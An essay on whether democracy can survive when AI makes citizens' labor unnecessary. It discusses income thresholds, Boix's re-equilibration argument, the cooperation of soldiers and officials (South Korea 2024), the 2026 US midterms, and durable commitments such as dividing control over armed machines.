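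The Argentine threshold also has exceptions. When Turkey stopped meeting the minimum standard for an electoral democracy, sometime between 2016 and 2018, it was 70 percent richer than Argentina had been. The Maldives was another exception, and Thailand nearly became one with its 2014 coup. The political scientist Daniel Treisman wrote in Good Authority that no democracy had failed with an income above $22,000 per person or after lasting 65 years. Researchers can always find some income above which no democracy has failed yet, so the exact figure matters less than the strong general link between income and democratic survival.

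Wealth seems to protect elections better than it protects the limits on the winners. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) write in *Democracy Report 2026* that the United States has lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. Their measure of how well the legislature constrains the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in more than a century, while their measures of elections stayed stable.

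Wealth itself may not protect democracies. *Income and Democracy* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2004) found that the link between income and democracy since the Second World War disappears after accounting for lasting differences between countries. Some countries may have become both rich and democratic because of something in their earlier history. If part of the cause was that employers and governments needed educated people, money from AI would not replace that need.

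The record also leaves out the countries most relevant here. Przeworski and Limongi set aside major fuel exporters, and Brownlee and Miao did not count income from natural resources. Their results therefore show that democracies last where people produce most of the wealth. Liddiard, in *Is Populism Really a Problem for Democracy?*, lists Venezuela, a large oil exporter, and Turkey among the wealthiest democracies ever to become autocracies. Despite Norway's success, a country that gets most of its wealth from AI might have more in common with the states these researchers excluded than with those they counted. Przeworski doubts that past numbers are enough to predict the future, according to *How Democracies End*, The Common Reader's review of his later book.

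### Boix on elections after automation

Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, explains how rich democracies might cope with AI. He starts from the fact that a democracy needs losers who accept defeat, which they do if it leaves them better off than getting rid of elections would. They have more reason to accept defeat when the winners would tax them less and when it is harder to exclude other people by fraud or force.

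In a made-up example, elections cost the rich 20 units of income a year in extra taxes. Ending elections would cost them 15 in strikes and reluctant work, and another 10 for police and soldiers, so they are 5 better off accepting democracy. If automation reduced those two costs to 1 and 4, and voters without jobs raised the tax bill to 30, ending elections would leave the rich 25 better off.

Boix gives several reasons why a rich democracy might avoid this. People mind taxes less as they become richer, and digital assets are easy to move abroad. He relies most on what he calls "re-equilibration." When AI harms voters, politicians who want to be reelected respond with measures such as training, income support or limits on the technology, before the conflict becomes bad enough to destroy democracy.

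Boix considers two scenarios. In quasi-automation, which in 2021 he thought more likely, firms still need highly skilled workers, while in full automation they need no workers at all. His optimism fits the first scenario much better. Firms that hire only a small part of the population may resist spending on schools and health that no longer gives them better workers, and voters without good jobs may ask for money instead of those services. Elections would then settle a dispute in which one side mostly gains what the other loses. Boix adds in a note that if AI made central planning efficient, control of the state would become far more valuable, which would raise the stakes of every election.

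Re-equilibration also requires politicians to listen to ordinary voters. Until the early 1990s, the richest 0.01 percent of American households gave 10 to 15 percent of federal campaign money. By 2012 they gave 40 percent, four times as much as unions, which had once roughly matched them. Boix argues that inequality does not endanger democracy when national income is high. *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy*, published by the American teachers' union AFT, gives a reason to doubt this. Inequality did not reliably predict the military coups of the twentieth century, but it may make democracies more vulnerable to elected leaders who gradually weaken them.

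### Who still has to obey

An election changes who holds power only if many people cooperate. Officials count the ballots, judges settle disputes, the loser leaves, and civil servants, police officers and soldiers begin to take orders from the winner. Each of them does this partly because they expect the others to. A general who backs a defeated president is in serious trouble if nobody joins him. Such expectations can keep this system working even if most citizens have no economic leverage, and they are the best reason to think that citizens could keep their rights after those in power no longer need their labor.

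South Korea came close to losing its democracy in December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late one evening and sent troops to parliament. Staff blocked the doors, 190 legislators got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law, and commanders did not carry out orders to drag the legislators out. Yoon backed down about six hours after his declaration, and the Constitutional Court removed him the following April. The outcome that night depended much more on the soldiers' hesitation than on the threat of a strike.

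Automation could affect each of these steps:

| Step | Who has to cooperate now | What automation could change |
|---|---|---|
| Counting votes | Thousands of local officials and volunteers | Fewer people could notice or refuse a false count |
| Settling disputes | Judges | AI could draft rulings, but others would still have to obey them |
| Carrying out rulings | Civil servants and police | Software could follow whoever controls it |
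| Refusing unlawful orders | Officers and soldiers | Machines might refuse only if someone had built them to |
| Dividing command | Governors, legislators and separate agencies | Whoever controlled the software could bypass them |

Elections and courts need far fewer people than an economy does, so they could keep working after most citizens had lost their jobs. But a ruler who wanted to escape their limits would also have fewer people to replace. Replacing soldiers with machines would remove the check that saved South Korea's parliament, since soldiers can refuse orders. A democracy could still allow automated production while forbidding much of the automation of government, because these are separate decisions.

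### The 2026 midterms

In November 2026, American voters gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress starting in January. Candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that people blamed on data centers. The law firm WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*). The publication Transformer concluded that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly, groups favoring safety did well, and strong AI legislation had become much more likely (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*).

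This is good evidence for Boix's re-equilibration. Many voters were unhappy about AI, and politicians noticed, despite the industry's campaign groups. The local votes against data centers had more direct effects, since some restricted construction immediately.

But Transformer also judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the winners may feel free to turn to other issues. President Trump can also veto whatever Congress passes. The more basic limit is that unemployment was only 4 percent at the time of the election. Most people who worried about losing their jobs to AI still had them, and people still counted the votes. The midterms show that voters can move AI policy while the economy needs them, which the need explanation also predicts.

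### Using leverage before it fades

If votes might lose power once labor does, citizens should use the leverage they have now to secure lasting rights. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a theoretical paper on why capitalism persists, argues that the welfare state and constitutional social rights can bind an elite in years without unrest, just as the vote does in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. The paper's main example is Bismarck, who introduced social insurance in the 1880s while banning the party whose supporters he was trying to win over.

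Another reason to act early, according to *AI's Economic Peril* (2023), is that inequality can weaken democracy, and a weakened democracy may adopt policies that increase inequality further. Brookings' *AI's economic peril to democracy* recommends stronger unions, more secure elections, and a say for workers in how employers use technology.

Employers, by contrast, gain by waiting. Suppose strikes would cost an owner 30 this year, 20 next year, 10 the year after and nothing from then on. The owner can expect to lose 60 in total by refusing a demand, so workers can win a permanent right worth up to 60. If they wait a year, they can win at most 30, and if they wait two years, at most 10. An owner who expects this decline will stall, perhaps by offering a temporary raise.

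The weak point in the timing argument is that past elites kept their promises partly because the threat could return. A government that took back the vote in 1920 would have faced much the same workers the next year, and might soon have needed soldiers again. If machines replace labor permanently, that threat will not return. In the example based on Boix, ending elections came to cost the rich 5 a year and save them 30. Rights won today will survive that change only if they add more than 25 a year to the cost of ending elections, without relying on strikes. Citizens would therefore have to use their present leverage to create obstacles to ending elections that remain after that leverage is gone.

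### Commitments that would be hard to reverse

A commitment is hardest to reverse when many separate people would have to agree to the change or carry it out. A yearly payment is among the easiest to reverse. In Alaska, for example, one governor halved the dividend that residents receive.

| Commitment | Why it is hard to reverse | How a government might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes in the constitution | In the US, an amendment needs two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states | Hold elections but restrict rivals |
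| A constitutional right to a minimum income | Courts can enforce it against a hostile majority | Replace the judges or ignore them |
| Pensions that people have paid into | Millions would lose something they believe they earned | Raise the pension age or freeze payments |
| Police and military machines under several independent authorities | A ruler would have to win over or defeat each one | Declare an emergency or secretly alter the software |
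| Minimum numbers of human police, soldiers and election staff | Replacing them takes time, and people would notice | Leave vacancies unfilled |

Pensions are durable but far from safe. Among the changes the OECD lists, Belgium is raising its pension age from 65 to 67 by 2030, which mostly affects people who have not retired yet. But Slovakia has frozen an annual bonus for existing pensioners from 2026 to 2028. Votes can also be less equal than they seem. Britain let university graduates and some business owners cast extra ballots until 1950, according to the University of Bath.

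Dividing control over armed machines should probably come first, because every other commitment in the table depends on someone being able to enforce it. Kuwait's constitution did not stop the emir from suspending parts of it. Control is also easiest to divide before governments have bought the machines and grown used to commanding them from one place.

### Open models and political voice

Open models can help people use their rights. A volunteer could use one to search years of council minutes and contracts, or compare police reports with court records, without sending anything to a company that might refuse the work or report it. Election observers could use one to check photographs of local result sheets against the official totals. Labor organizers already use AI in similar ways. Next Big Idea Club's *Democracy 2.0* describes apps that help service workers report safety violations, though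 these tools don't have to run on open models.

Boix found little evidence that earlier digital tools had helped opposition movements bring democracy to autocracies. People who uncover a false vote count still need a judge who will hear the case and police who will carry out the ruling. Where they have both, an open model can help them work faster and make them harder to silence. A ruler who can ignore the judge and control the streets with machines may not bother to silence them.
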